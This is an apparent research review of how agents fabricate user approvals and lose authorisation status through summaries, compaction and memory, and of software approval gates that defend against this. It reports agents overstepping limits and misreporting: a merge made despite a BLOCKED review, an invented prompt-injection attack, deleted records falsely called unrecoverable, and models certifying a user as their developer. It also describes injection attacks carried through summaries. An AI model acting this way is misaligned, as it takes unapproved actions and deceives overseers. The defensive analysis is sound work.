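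A better summariser kept wording about verification in 98 percent of cases, up from 59 percent, but the two reviewers tested still approved 43 and 48 percent of the risky actions. Its summaries tended to state the authorisation before the caveat, as in "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available." A reader can easily take the second sentence as a minor remark about paperwork.

Summaries can lose the status of task results in the same way. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes a Claude Code session on 11 July in which a script was sending queries to an outside service. Two results appeared on the screen, but a timeout killed the script before it saved them. The compaction summary listed both queries as completed, and a later session, running a different model version, accepted this. The output file contained only eleven failed attempts. The summary had kept the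 results but left out the failure of the process, much as a summary can keep an approval but leave out that it was unverified. The paper doesn't explain how a script that was killed before saving its results left those eleven entries, and its evidence is mainly this one observation by one user.

Memory systems also lose track of who said something. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories for *When Memory Becomes Authority*. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but in one it came from the user and in the other it came from a source that could not authorise its later use, such as an assistant's suggestion that the user never took up. The researchers ran the pairs through seven ways of writing memories, each with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one stored memory gave a claim more authority than its source allowed. The exception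 stored none of the unauthorised claims.

On average, the systems left out 74 percent of the unauthorised claims, which is safe only because the claims were lost. Of the claims they kept, about two-thirds lost the limits that came with their source. When models then acted on memories stripped of their source, they took the prohibited action in 50.3 percent of cases. They took the same kind of action in 49.4 percent of cases when the user had authorised it, so real authorisation made almost no difference.

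### Memory that creates permissions

Cerruti and colleagues tested the third stage of the example, in which a memory file turns a remark into a permission. One model, the writer, kept notes on a simulated organisation whose permissions changed over time. Another, the executor, received only a request and those notes. In one case, a buyer had permission to order lunches and coffee from a caterer, and a manager later narrowed it to lunches. A purchasing record then listed the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The writer copied this category into its record of the permission, and the executor ordered $6,000 of refreshments.

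Even with no one attacking the system, writers recorded false permissions for up to 45.4 percent of the unauthorised requests when they updated structured notes a little at a time. Executors acted on these false permissions in 99.0 percent of trials. After the researchers replaced the faulty notes with correct ones, the executor took the unauthorised action in only 1 of 390 trials. Replacing the executor with another model made almost no difference. A more careful agent at the fourth stage would therefore be unlikely to help, because it has no way to know that the note is wrong.

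Unauthorised actions were far more common when the writer updated its notes in small steps, averaging 27.7 percent, than when it read the whole history at once, averaging 0.8 percent. A writer working in small steps sees only its previous notes and the newest messages, so an error stays in the notes until something corrects it. Writers also misread remarks that only repeated an old permission, or failed to record that someone had withdrawn one.

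Agents can treat their own past actions as permission. When the researchers fed the executor's log back to the writer, the writer created 171 permission records that cited only the executor's own entries. When they replaced the log with neutral entries, it created 4. In the example, if the agent logs on Thursday that it deleted some tables, that entry could be used the next week as evidence that it is allowed to delete more.

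### Telling the reviewer not to trust unverified claims

Telling the reviewer to accept an authorisation only if someone has explicitly verified it helps some models but not others. When Hu tested this instruction on six models, the effect of removing the marker disappeared in Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-7B but grew in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which failed to apply the rule to claims that had lost their marker. Llama-3.1-8B became too strict to be useful, refusing many safe actions even when the note called their authorisation verified.

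Putting the status in a structured field doesn't reliably preserve it either if a model then rewrites the field. Llama-3.1-8B kept the caveat in all its summaries when it appeared in ordinary prose, but in only 10 percent when it appeared in a data field. Qwen2.5-7B showed the reverse pattern, keeping the caveat 85 to 88 percent of the time from a field and 20 to 25 percent from prose. A developer who chose the format that suits one model could therefore lose more caveats after switching to the other.

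Labels work better when software stores them separately from the text that the model rewrites. Zhan and colleagues had a model identify the message each memory came from, and software then assigned the memory a level of authority based on who wrote that message. Prohibited actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, while completed legitimate tasks went from 139 to 140. The system completed only 40 percent of the legitimate tasks. In 94 of the 350 legitimate cases, it had never stored the fact it needed, and in another 116 it had stored the fact but still didn't complete the task. In a separate test that wrote the source into the memory as prose, the rate of prohibited actions was still 40.5 percent.

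Knowing the source of a permission isn't always enough, however. Cerruti and colleagues tried a filter that deleted any permission that cited someone without the power to grant it. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5 to 7.3 percent, but legitimate ones fell from 93.1 to 53.2 percent, because the filter also deleted real permissions that also cited a colleague. Some false permissions got past the filter because they named the right manager but misstated what the manager had allowed.

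Rebuilding the notes from the full original record worked better. When the writer did this every three updates, unauthorised actions averaged 4.3 percent and legitimate ones rose slightly, but the writer had to process up to three times as much input. The benefit can fade quickly. In one small test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5 percent when the rebuild came after the misleading messages, and 48.1 percent when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

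### Why text without its author is not enough

Fei and colleagues studied authorisers, programs that work out what an agent may do from the user's latest request and block everything else. Their main example, Progent, turns the request into a list of permitted tools and settings. This works only if the latest user message contains the user's words. But in all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded in Claude Code and Codex, the harness inserted the summary as a user message.

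In one case, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. One of the transactions contains a hidden instruction to pay an attacker, and Progent blocks the transfer because the user only asked a question. When the session is compacted, the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as a new request and permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker.

A better model can't fully solve this, because genuine and false records may look the same. The researchers prove a limit for any authoriser that sees only text, with no separate information about who wrote which part:

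*p*(genuine) − *p*(false) ≤ *d*

Here *p*(genuine) is the probability that the authoriser allows an action when the record behind it is genuine, and *p*(false) is the same probability when the record is false. The distance *d* measures the statistical difference between the text of genuine and false records. It ranges from 0, if the two are indistinguishable, to 1, if they never overlap. If *d* is 0, the authoriser accepts genuine and false records equally often. If *d* is 0.1, an authoriser that accepts 95 percent of genuine records must accept at least 85 percent of false ones.

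Fei and colleagues have an attacker in mind, but the proof compares two sources of text and doesn't depend on anyone's motives. It should apply equally to a summary that contains "deletion approved" by mistake, since a real approval would produce the same two words.

Their experiments with newer models fit this result. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 flagged hidden instructions as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account or address. They mostly failed to flag the attacker's account number when it appeared as ordinary data, where it looks just like a legitimate one. In another test, a user gave the landlord's account number, asked about a notice that contained a different number, and asked the agent to pay the rent after compaction. Policies based on the user's own words never allowed payment to the account in the notice, but policies based on the summary allowed it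 in 91 percent of cases with one policy-writing model and 59 percent with another.

A summary that leaves out details can also widen a permission. Of 410 banking policies based on summaries that had dropped the attacker's account, 78 still allowed the transfer because they didn't limit who could receive money. The summary "User is fine with deletion" has the same defect because it leaves out which tables.

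### Carrying the user's words past the summary

The remedy that Fei and colleagues propose is to give the agent and the authoriser different inputs. The agent still reads the summary, but the authoriser reads only the user's messages, unchanged, and the output of any tools the developer has chosen to trust. A gate protects this input in three steps:

1. When a message arrives from the user, the harness attaches a cryptographic tag that covers its exact words and its position in the session.
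2. At compaction, the harness copies every tagged message word for word and tags the complete list in order.
3. Before the authoriser decides what to permit, the gate checks the tags, the order and whether any message is missing. If a check fails, the agent may do nothing.

The last check matters when a user changes their mind. Suppose the user writes "delete the old tables" and later "wait, keep them". If the second message goes missing, the first is still genuine and carries a valid tag. A version of the gate that did not check for missing messages accepted such incomplete lists in all 76 test transcripts.

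The researchers reran 40 attacked sessions after compaction, with these results:

| What the authoriser reads | What the agent reads | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Latest message only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
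| User's messages, through the gate | User's messages only | 1 | 26 |
| Original request, no compaction | Full conversation | 2 | 27 |

The one attack that got through the gate had also succeeded without compaction. Agents that read a summary completed far fewer tasks than the 27 completed without compaction, but most of that drop seems to come from the summary rather than the gate. With the summary presented as a tool result, the agent completed 19 tasks with the gate and 18 without it. Agents that read only the user's messages did nearly as well as those with the full conversation. That may not hold for long projects, where an agent would have to redo hours of work whose results it could no longer see.

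A simpler way to keep the summary out of the decision is to fix the permissions at the user's first request. But agents then completed the second of two tasks in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 when the authoriser considered each request separately. In October 2026, OpenAI instead changed the reviewer model in Codex to attribute summaries to the assistant. A filter that Fei and colleagues built on this idea passed on the same text as the gate in all 40 sessions. It failed when old messages came back through a file that the agent could edit, because it didn't check whether they were genuine.

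The gate has been tested only on replayed sessions, not in a product. It also relies on the harness to identify which messages came from the user. If a harness tagged everything under the user's role label as written by the user, it would certify automatic notices about background jobs along with the user's real replies.

In the example with the old tables, the authoriser would see the user's remark about asking finance and would have no good reason to permit a deletion. Approvals are harder to check because users often give them by typing "yes" to a question the agent wrote, and the gate leaves out the agent's text. After compaction, the authoriser would know that the user had agreed to something, but not what it was. The harness would have to store the exact question or action together with the answer.

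## Whether fabricated approval is hallucination, sycophancy or deception

A complete log can show that the user never answered, but not why the model wrote that they had. The model may have filled a gap with likely text, told the user what they wanted to hear, invented the approval so it could finish its task, or lied. These explanations lead to different predictions about which answers an agent invents and when.

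### Filling a gap with likely text

A *hallucination* is a plausible falsehood that a model states confidently. If fabricated approval is a hallucination, the model fills in the user's missing reply with the most likely one. Invented replies should then resemble ordinary ones, and models should also invent other things that the text makes likely, whether or not anyone benefits.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucinations follow from the way developers train and score models. They first compare writing a valid statement with the easier job of judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that often misjudges must also often write falsehoods:

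*err* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here *err* is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, and *m* is how often the model misclassifies statements when half are valid and half are random errors. *V* and *E* are the sets of valid and erroneous statements that the model could plausibly write, and *δ* measures miscalibration, which is usually small after the first stage of training. Each person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny, and a model can't work out a date it has never seen from any pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays.

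This half of the argument fits fabricated approval poorly, because a model can't know a birthday that its training data left out, but the record of a conversation shows whether the user has replied. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" also gives a closer example, in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered "2" or "3", although the prompt contained the word.

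The other half of the argument is that tests reward guessing. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests therefore teach them to guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

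The same arithmetic extends to an agent with an open question. Suppose that an automatic test gives one point for a task done as the user wanted and none if the agent stops to ask. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, going ahead scores *p* on average and waiting scores 0, so going ahead always pays. If the test also deducts *c* points for an unwanted action, the average becomes *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), and going ahead pays only when

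*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct action, zero for asking the user, and minus nine for a wrong action. An agent should then act only if it is more than 90 percent sure. If wrong actions had no penalty, guessing would score better on average than asking. This incentive explains well why some agents act before the user answers. It explains less well why others first write "Yes, go ahead" as if the user had said it, since the test would give the same score without those words.

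The available evidence suggests that some replies to Kalai and colleagues are too pessimistic about whether better scoring would help. One of these, *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), argues that a model cannot detect that it lacks grounds for a claim, so "I don't know" would be one more learned pattern of words. But in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for admitting ignorance during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites earlier findings that larger models can estimate fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice questions are right.

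*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four widely used benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer, but argues that new scoring rules would change how models learn only where a benchmark is also used for training. One such benchmark is GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The paper cites a result linking training on GSM8K to hallucination in tool use, and attributes this to the lack of any reward for declining.

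The objection in *Incentives or Ontology?* is even weaker for approvals, because the model's input contains everything needed to determine whether the user has replied. The model may not use the labels in that input, however, and the role probes suggest that it often relies on style instead.

### Files and attacks that did not exist

Models also respond to things they never received. In *Improving Trust*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a ChatGPT user describes sending the message "How's about this then?" before attaching a new recording of a song. ChatGPT answered with a detailed critique of the "new version", including its melody. An agent from Instinct, the startup whose agent bought the bikini, reportedly made a similar mistake and insisted that its user had sent a photo.

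In the ChatGPT case, the user announced a recording, so a critique was the natural text to come next. An answer is likewise the natural text to follow a question. The invented recording gave nobody permission and removed no obstacle, which favours hallucination over the other explanations.

In *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*, the programmer therealjhuber describes a long session with Claude Opus 4.8 in which the agent wrote, on 30 May 2026, that it had found a prompt-injection attempt in a project file. Two minutes later it searched for the text, found nothing and withdrew the claim. Twelve minutes after that, it repeated the claim in a question box and asked the user how to proceed. The user chose to investigate, then asked whether the attack was real, and the agent admitted that it had made the attack up.

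In this case the user gave a genuine answer, but about something that wasn't real. therealjhuber suspects that the model drew on what the session had emphasised, because its operating manual was full of warnings about prompt injection and some tool output had been unreliable that night. This is an outsider's guess, and Claude itself wrote much of the account, but the guess fits a model that writes whatever the surrounding text makes likely.

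The hallucination explanation, that the model wrote likely text, can fit almost any case unless someone measures the likelihood. Researchers could take many sessions that stop at an open question, add the label that marks a user turn, and record the probabilities an open-weight model gives to different replies. They could then remove the label, let the agent's own turn continue, and see whether it invents replies at similar frequencies. Dwyer's typo case would be hard to explain as hallucination, because nobody had asked a question and an order to keep five bad typos and publish doesn't look like the most predictable thing for a writer to say.

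### Whether mistaking the speaker is a separate category

Dwyer objects to calling these failures hallucinations at all. He describes the "who said what" bug as "categorically distinct" from them.

Whether he is right depends on how hallucination is defined and whether the harness labeled the record correctly. Researchers often distinguish *extrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the training data or the outside world, from *intrinsic* ones, which contradict the prompt. If the record was labeled correctly and the model misread it, "that was your message" contradicted the prompt and was an intrinsic hallucination. If the harness had mislabeled the record, as he first suspected, the model did not hallucinate at that point.

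He has a better case on practical grounds. "Please deploy" is an order, so it can't be false the way a wrong birthday is, and the agent's only mistake is about who said it. Giving a model reference documents, a common remedy for wrong facts, would not fix that. The consequences also differ, because an agent that mistakes the speaker obeys the wrong party. A speaker attribution error is best seen as a hallucination about the conversation itself, and it needs its own remedy.

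### Sycophancy when the user has said nothing

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Training models on human ratings partly causes it, because raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so the same ratings can encourage hallucination.

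Sycophancy doesn't easily explain an invented approval, because the user hasn't said anything for the agent to agree with. The agent could still go by the user's earlier messages, but then the approvals it invents should match what that user is known to want. Janus's case fits, because he had been typing "Yes please" for most of the session. But an agent trying to please bjackman or bretonium would have stopped. bjackman had told the agent in capital letters to write no code, and it invented a "yes" to writing code. bretonium gave an explicit "no", and the agent found reasons to go ahead anyway.

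In a stronger version of the sycophancy explanation, the invented user is the sycophantic one. When a model writes the user's part, it may make the user far more agreeable than real people are. Researchers have measured this because developers often test agents on *simulated users*, which are models that play the customer.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks. It found the simulated users "excessively cooperative". When the agent made an error, they tended to change course quietly instead of complaining, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 100-point index of resemblance to real users, the best model scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that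 39.2 percent of simulated users' turns contained words such as "please" and "thank you", against 19.9 percent of human turns. The pleasant tone of many invented approvals is therefore typical of models that write as users.

Politeness isn't consent, though, and Chen tested something closer to a decision in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026). Chen took 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, a model read the conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message. A second model then classified the real message and the simulated one.

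Among customers who never bought, 25.1 percent of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5 percent of the simulated ones. Messages that weighed up the offer made up 21.9 percent of the real messages and 40.1 percent of the simulated ones. Where a real customer wrote "not now" and left, the simulated customer asked about the price. The simulated refusals were softer, but the simulated customers still made essentially no purchases that the real ones had not made, so an agent waiting for permission would still not have received any.

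Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, found that most of the models tested were the opposite of agreeable. Huang took conversations in which ChatGPT had disputed or endorsed a user's opinion, had models write the user's next message, and counted how often that message disputed ChatGPT's reply or insisted on the user's view.

| Who wrote the user's next message | Pushback after the assistant disagreed | Pushback after the assistant agreed |
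|---|---|---|
| Real users, full sample | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna, full sample | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| Real users, smaller sample | 21.2% | 9.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, smaller sample | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, smaller sample | 13.5% | 7.1% |

When GPT-6 Luna played the user, its replies depended mostly on whether the assistant was right. After the assistant disagreed with the user, Luna pushed back 21.1 percent of the time if a judging model considered the assistant correct, and 48.8 percent of the time if not. It even disputed assistants that had endorsed the user's opinion. Both the judge and Luna are OpenAI models, so "correct" partly means what OpenAI's models consider correct.

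This suggests a way to reconcile the findings. An agent usually proposes an action because the text so far makes it look right. If the same model then writes the user's answer and judges the proposal by the same standard, it will nearly always approve its own proposal, even though it would write a stubborn user in other circumstances. Dwyer's invented user, who overruled the agent about the typos, is an exception.

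None of these experiments tested the situation in which agents invent approvals. The researchers told the models to play a user, an instruction agents don't get in the middle of a job, and did not separately measure replies to "Shall I go ahead?" Existing checks on simulated users could also miss the problem. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) instructed some simulated users to approve broken work, and these received higher combined scores from three earlier evaluation methods than the unmodified ones did. The paper also cites reports of simulated users that gave "ungrounded confirmations" or claimed to have done things they never did.

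If the imagined user really is too agreeable, the model assigns too high a probability to text in which the user approves. The stronger version of the sycophancy explanation therefore adds detail to the hallucination explanation rather than competing with it.

### Pressure to finish

Developers reward agents for completing tasks, which an agent can't do while it waits for an answer from the user. Training could therefore teach a model to get past such obstacles, including by inventing a "yes". If this explanation is right, agents will mostly invent answers that let the work continue.

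Janus's commit and bjackman's implementation fit, but the "That's enough, thanks!" in Dwyer's flight search does not, because it removed work.

One could reply that stopping is also a way to finish. The agent had a fare to recommend, and declaring the search sufficient was the quickest way to a result. The typo case fits too, since the invented user waived the corrections and went straight to publication. But an explanation that covers both "carry on" and "stop" has to predict which one to expect. This one does so only if it holds that the agent will invent whichever answer leads soonest to something that looks finished.

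Even then, some inventions don't fit. The reply about CLAUDE.md added a new default setting to the work the agent had proposed. Young's monitoring agents gave themselves new instructions in an endless loop. The imaginary attack in therealjhuber's session delayed the work because the agent stopped to ask what to do about it.

The same session does contain an example of haste. A second agent was reviewing a change to the documentation, and Claude sent the command to merge it in the same batch as the command to read the verdict. The verdict was "BLOCKED", but the merge had already gone through. therealjhuber says nobody had asked Claude to hurry. Claude merged without approval but did not claim to have it. Pressure to finish explains this kind of failure more easily than it explains an invented reply, because an agent in a hurry can skip a check without pretending that it passed.

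A single experiment could separate several of these explanations. After an agent has searched most of the routes, the researcher has it ask either "Shall I search the rest?" or "Shall I stop here?", and nobody answers. If the agent invents a "yes" to both questions, it is imitating either the usual form of an answer or an agreeable user. If it invents a "no" to the first and a "yes" to the second, it is choosing whichever answer lets it finish sooner. The researcher would also vary the user's earlier messages, so that some users plainly want a thorough search and others want a quick one. If the agent is being sycophantic towards the real user, its invented answers should change with those messages.

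### What deception would require

An agent that tells its user "you approved this" when the user did not has made a false claim. The claim is *deception*, in the sense used here, only if the model has the information that no approval came when it makes the claim, and makes it because of what someone will then believe. An agent that lacks this information is mistaken, while one that isn't making the claim for its effect on someone's beliefs is being careless about whether it is true.

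The clearest evidence of deception would be a reasoning trace in which the model notes that the user hasn't answered and decides to report that they have. No published trace shows this. The agent in Antigravity noted that it was awaiting confirmation and edited the file anyway, but it didn't claim to have approval. In bretonium's case, the agent reasoned that "no" meant "yes", and its actions matched that reasoning. Traces can neither prove deception nor rule it out, because a model writes them as it writes any other text and may leave out what drove the action.

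Researchers could train a probe to distinguish sessions where the user had answered from those where they had not, then read it when the agent claims approval. A reading of "not answered" would support deception, while "answered" would indicate a sincere error. As with the role probes, outsiders could do this with open-weight models but not with Claude.

A third kind of evidence is the model's behaviour. A model that deceives should make the false claim more often when it has something to gain and less often when the user can easily check. The known cases don't seem to fit this pattern. Dwyer's agent wrote the invented order into the conversation, where he could read it, and Young's agents wrote theirs when nobody was watching. An agent that secretly added an approval to its session's transcript file would be stronger evidence of deception.

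People more often suspect deception when an agent misreports its own work. The best-known case involves an agent from Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing it. According to a Fortune report retold in Kida Huang's *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (2026), the investor Jason Lemkin spent days in 2025 building a product with the agent and wrote his main restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and created 4,000 fake user records. It then falsely told him that the deleted data was unrecoverable.

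The essay says that the agent made the fake records "to cover the damage". That would be deception, but the reported facts don't establish the motive. Agents often generate sample data when a program needs some, and a model can say that data is lost without having checked. To distinguish deception from these explanations, an investigator would need the order of events and any record of whether the agent had tested the recovery function before it answered. Even if the agent did lie, its false report came after the act, whereas a fabricated approval usually comes before, when there is no damage to hide.

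### Models that verified a user by their own test

In the Replit case, the agent made false claims about data. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, studied false claims about the user's authority, which are closer to fabricated approval. They told each of five models that the user was one of its original developers, and all five replied that they couldn't verify this. They then asked each model to write ten questions that would identify a real developer, answered the questions with technical material, largely from public documentation, and asked for a verdict of "Verified", "Not Verified" or "Cannot Verify".

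| Model | Response to the request for a test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Refused, because it had no way to check the answers | Cannot verify |
| ChatGPT | Tested knowledge, and said that knowledge doesn't prove identity | Cannot verify |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Wrote and graded a test | Verified |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Wrote and graded a test | Verified |
| Llama 3.2 | Wrote and graded a test | Accepted the user as its developer |

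Qwen welcomed the user back to the team. Qwen and Mistral both asked for some information that only insiders would have, so neither could tell whether the answers were right. The models that said "Verified" had written the questions, decided what would count as a good answer and judged the answers themselves. Abbas and Xu don't report the number of runs, so the differences between models may be partly due to chance.

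An agent that writes its own "yes" is in a similar position, because the only evidence that the user agreed is text from the model. The verification case differs in that a real person was asking to be verified, so ordinary sycophancy could explain the result. The false verdict also seems to have given the user no new privileges. For Qwen and Mistral, the only evidence of this is their own answers when asked, but Llama later refused requests for server names and passwords, and none of the models had tools to misuse.

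When judging whether a model was being deceptive, an earlier correct statement in the log doesn't prove that the model was relying on that information when it made the false claim. In the experiment, Qwen and Mistral first said, correctly, that they couldn't verify anyone from a conversation, and a few messages later they said they had. A model produces each statement from the whole text so far, and by then the text included a test and some impressive answers. Opus 4.8 similarly withdrew its claim about the invented attack and later repeated it.

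### What agents say afterwards

The explanation an agent gives after a complaint may have played no part in the action, so it needs a separate test. An agent can invent an approval by mistaking who said what and then give a sycophantic or dishonest account of it, or it can invent one out of sycophancy or dishonesty and then make an honest mistake about who said what when explaining it.

When an agent says it "misread the prompt" or "batched two steps", its explanation can be a fluent guess, like Llama's replies in the experiment by Abbas and Xu. Once Llama had accepted the user as its developer, it claimed that it could directly see its own settings, including a context limit of 512 tokens, along with its training data and the infrastructure it ran on. It had no evident access to any of these. Abbas and Xu were running it on a Windows computer, but it described something more like a Linux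 cloud server.

Sycophancy explains how agents respond to an accusation much better than it explains the fabricated approval, because by then a real and usually annoyed user has spoken. A sycophantic agent would give in when accused, even if it had been right. The agent in Cursor's plan mode apologised for the confusion, although it had correctly reported a message labelled as the user's. Dwyer's agent instead blamed him. Its denial could have been sincere if either the harness or the model had confused the speakers. But a dishonest agent might have given the same answer, so the denial alone doesn't show whether the agent was deceiving him.

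An agent's confession also needs checking, because it may be sycophantic. When therealjhuber asked whether the attack was real or a hallucination, the question suggested an answer, and a sycophantic model might have confessed to inventing a real attack. The confession was credible because the agent said it had searched the relevant files again and found no match, and the user could repeat that search. Later the user asked for a handoff document with no hallucinations in it. The agent promised to be accurate, but wrote that a command had returned a long run of consecutive numbers when it had returned an empty list. It corrected the error on rereading. Its promise was no more reliable than its earlier accounts, and the command's output was again the evidence that showed what had happened.

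### Predictions and evidence

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Invented replies resemble likely ones, and models also invent other missing inputs | The critique of a recording that ChatGPT never received; "yes" after a request to commit | The order to keep the typos and publish, which followed no question and seems unlikely |
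| Sycophancy towards the real user | The invented answer matches what this user wants | The invented "yes" after a session full of real ones | A "yes" to writing code, in the name of a user who had forbidden it |
| An imagined user who is too agreeable | Invented users approve more than real ones do | Simulated customers who are more polite and resist less | No invented purchases; most models in Huang's test pushed back more than people did |
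| Pressure to continue the task | Invented answers keep the work going | Invented approvals to commit and to implement | "That's enough, thanks!" |
| Pressure to reach a finished result | Invented answers take the shortest route to the end | The flight search; the published typos | New instructions in an endless monitoring loop; an imaginary attack that interrupted the work |
| Deception | The model carries the information that no answer came, and claims approval where this helps and is hard to check | False reports by the Replit agent, if it had checked before making them | Invented replies in plain view or with no audience; no such plan in the published reasoning |

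## Approval enforced by software instead of the conversation

Whichever explanation is right, a model that invents a "yes" can do damage only if the harness then runs the action. Developers can therefore take the decision away from the model by putting the action behind an approval gate. The argument for this design has four steps:

1. A model can write any text, including a "yes" in the user's style.
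2. A "yes" in the conversation therefore doesn't prove that a person decided anything.
3. If the harness makes a record only when the user presses a button, and the model can't make or change that record, the record proves that someone pressed the button.
4. If the harness runs an action only when it finds such a record, an invented "yes" can't set that action off.

The harness can identify which words came from the keyboard, so it can establish that the user typed "yes". The model still has to work out from the text what the user was agreeing to. *Intent Contracts* (2026) describes a plugin for the coding agent OpenCode that checks in software whether a quotation matches the original word for word. An invented "Yes, go ahead" would presumably fail this check, but a real "yes" to an earlier question would pass.

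The record doesn't prove that the user approved an action if the agent has a tool that can write to it. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) says saved permissions must be kept in a file the model can't write to in any mode, and suggests testing this by trying to write to the file with the agent's own tools. The design also fails if the agent can perform the same action another way, such as through a script.

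*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) compared asking an agent to stop with enforcing the stop in software. When a tool result contained a signal to halt, agents running six models stopped in 28 of 120 runs, and 20 of those 28 came from a single model. When the harness checked for the signal and ended the loop itself, all 120 runs stopped, as was certain in advance because the model had no part in the decision.

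### A worked example

Suppose an agent wants to delete fix-login, a branch (a separate line of work) in a project called shop. The harness needs two functions:

```
function execute(tool, params):            # the only route to the tool
    a = approvals.take(tool, hash(params)) # finds a record and removes it
    if a exists and a.user == owner and now < a.expires:
        return run(tool, params)
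    show_prompt(tool, params)              # the harness writes the prompt
    return "Not run: no valid approval from the user"
```

function on_allow(user, tool, params):     # runs only on a click on Allow
    approvals.add(user, tool, hash(params),
                  expires = now + 10 minutes)
```

Each approval is a record containing the user's identity, the tool, a *hash* of the exact parameters and an expiry time. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if one character changes. The harness deletes the record as it reads it, so each approval works only once.

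| Input | What the conversation contains | What the harness has stored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real yes | A request to delete fix-login | An approval for fix-login, after the user clicks Allow | The harness deletes the branch |
| An invented yes | "Yes, go ahead and delete it", written by the model | Nothing | The branch stays, and the user sees a prompt |
| A yes, then changed parameters | A request to delete fix-login, then a call to delete fix-login-2 | An approval for fix-login only | Both branches stay, and a new prompt names fix-login-2 |
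| No answer | A request to delete fix-login | Nothing | The branch stays, and the prompt remains open |

Even a real "yes" the user types in the chat has no effect, so the user has to confirm again in the prompt. A typed "no" like bretonium's leaves the store empty, however the model interprets it.

If the deletion fails, the approval is used up and the agent has to ask again. *Agenra* (2026) proves that each of its single-use permits similarly covers at most one attempt, even if that attempt fails. The proof assumes that only trusted software issues permits, that every protected action goes through the check, and that the harness handles requests one at a time.

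Joshi warns that a refusal that says only "denied" invites retries and workarounds, and recommends a message that names who or what refused and states that the action did not happen. Joshi says it is still an open question whether models then try the same action in another form.

The hash covers the name of the branch but not its contents. If a colleague adds work to fix-login after the user clicks Allow, the hash still matches and the harness deletes work that the user never considered. Teaching slides from UT Austin address this problem by including conditions in the approval. In one example, an instructor approves the publication of a makeup quiz, and the approval includes a hash of the questions and the condition that no student has attempted the quiz yet. For the branch, the harness could store the identifier of the latest commit and check that it hasn't changed just before the deletion.

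Such changes are common. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) looked at approvals for deployments and similar runs and found that in 296 of 542 commits, the approved object stayed the same while files it relied on changed.

### What the 2026 studies tested

Four papers from 2026 test designs of this kind, but only *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tests them against invented approval. Under its strict standard, an approval protects an action only if even someone who controls the agent can't produce the approval, and only if the approval is bound to exactly the action that runs.

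The researchers built a gateway that could ask for approval in nine ways. In one, the user confirms with a "yes" in the agent's own chat. Attacks on this version always succeed because the simulated agent can write the "yes" itself. The researchers also modelled the designs in Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols by proof. Tamarin found that an action can run without any person's approval when confirmation happens in the chat. It proved that this can't happen in the full design if the person decides from the trusted part of the prompt, only the owner can register the approving device, and the approval page shows the right action. These results confirm the logic of the argument, but they don't measure how often real agents invent a "yes" or how often a gate catches one.

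In the full design, the gateway runs on a separate computer and shows the action on the user's phone. The phone signs the action's hash, and the gateway runs the action it stored, even if the agent later sends a different one. Kodathala and colleagues scripted four post-approval attacks: changing the parameters, reusing an approval, extending a permission to a new recipient, and redirecting a file link. All four succeeded every time when the user had approved only the session as a whole, but none succeeded against the full design. The gateway takes about 3.5 milliseconds to answer a call that requires approval, not counting network delay or the time the person takes to respond.

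That standard assumes an attacker who controls the agent's whole computer. A model that invents a "yes" by mistake controls only its text and its tool calls, so a record on the same computer is enough if no tool can write to it. This fits the experiments, where a trusted prompt on the agent's own computer did as well as the phone in nearly every test.

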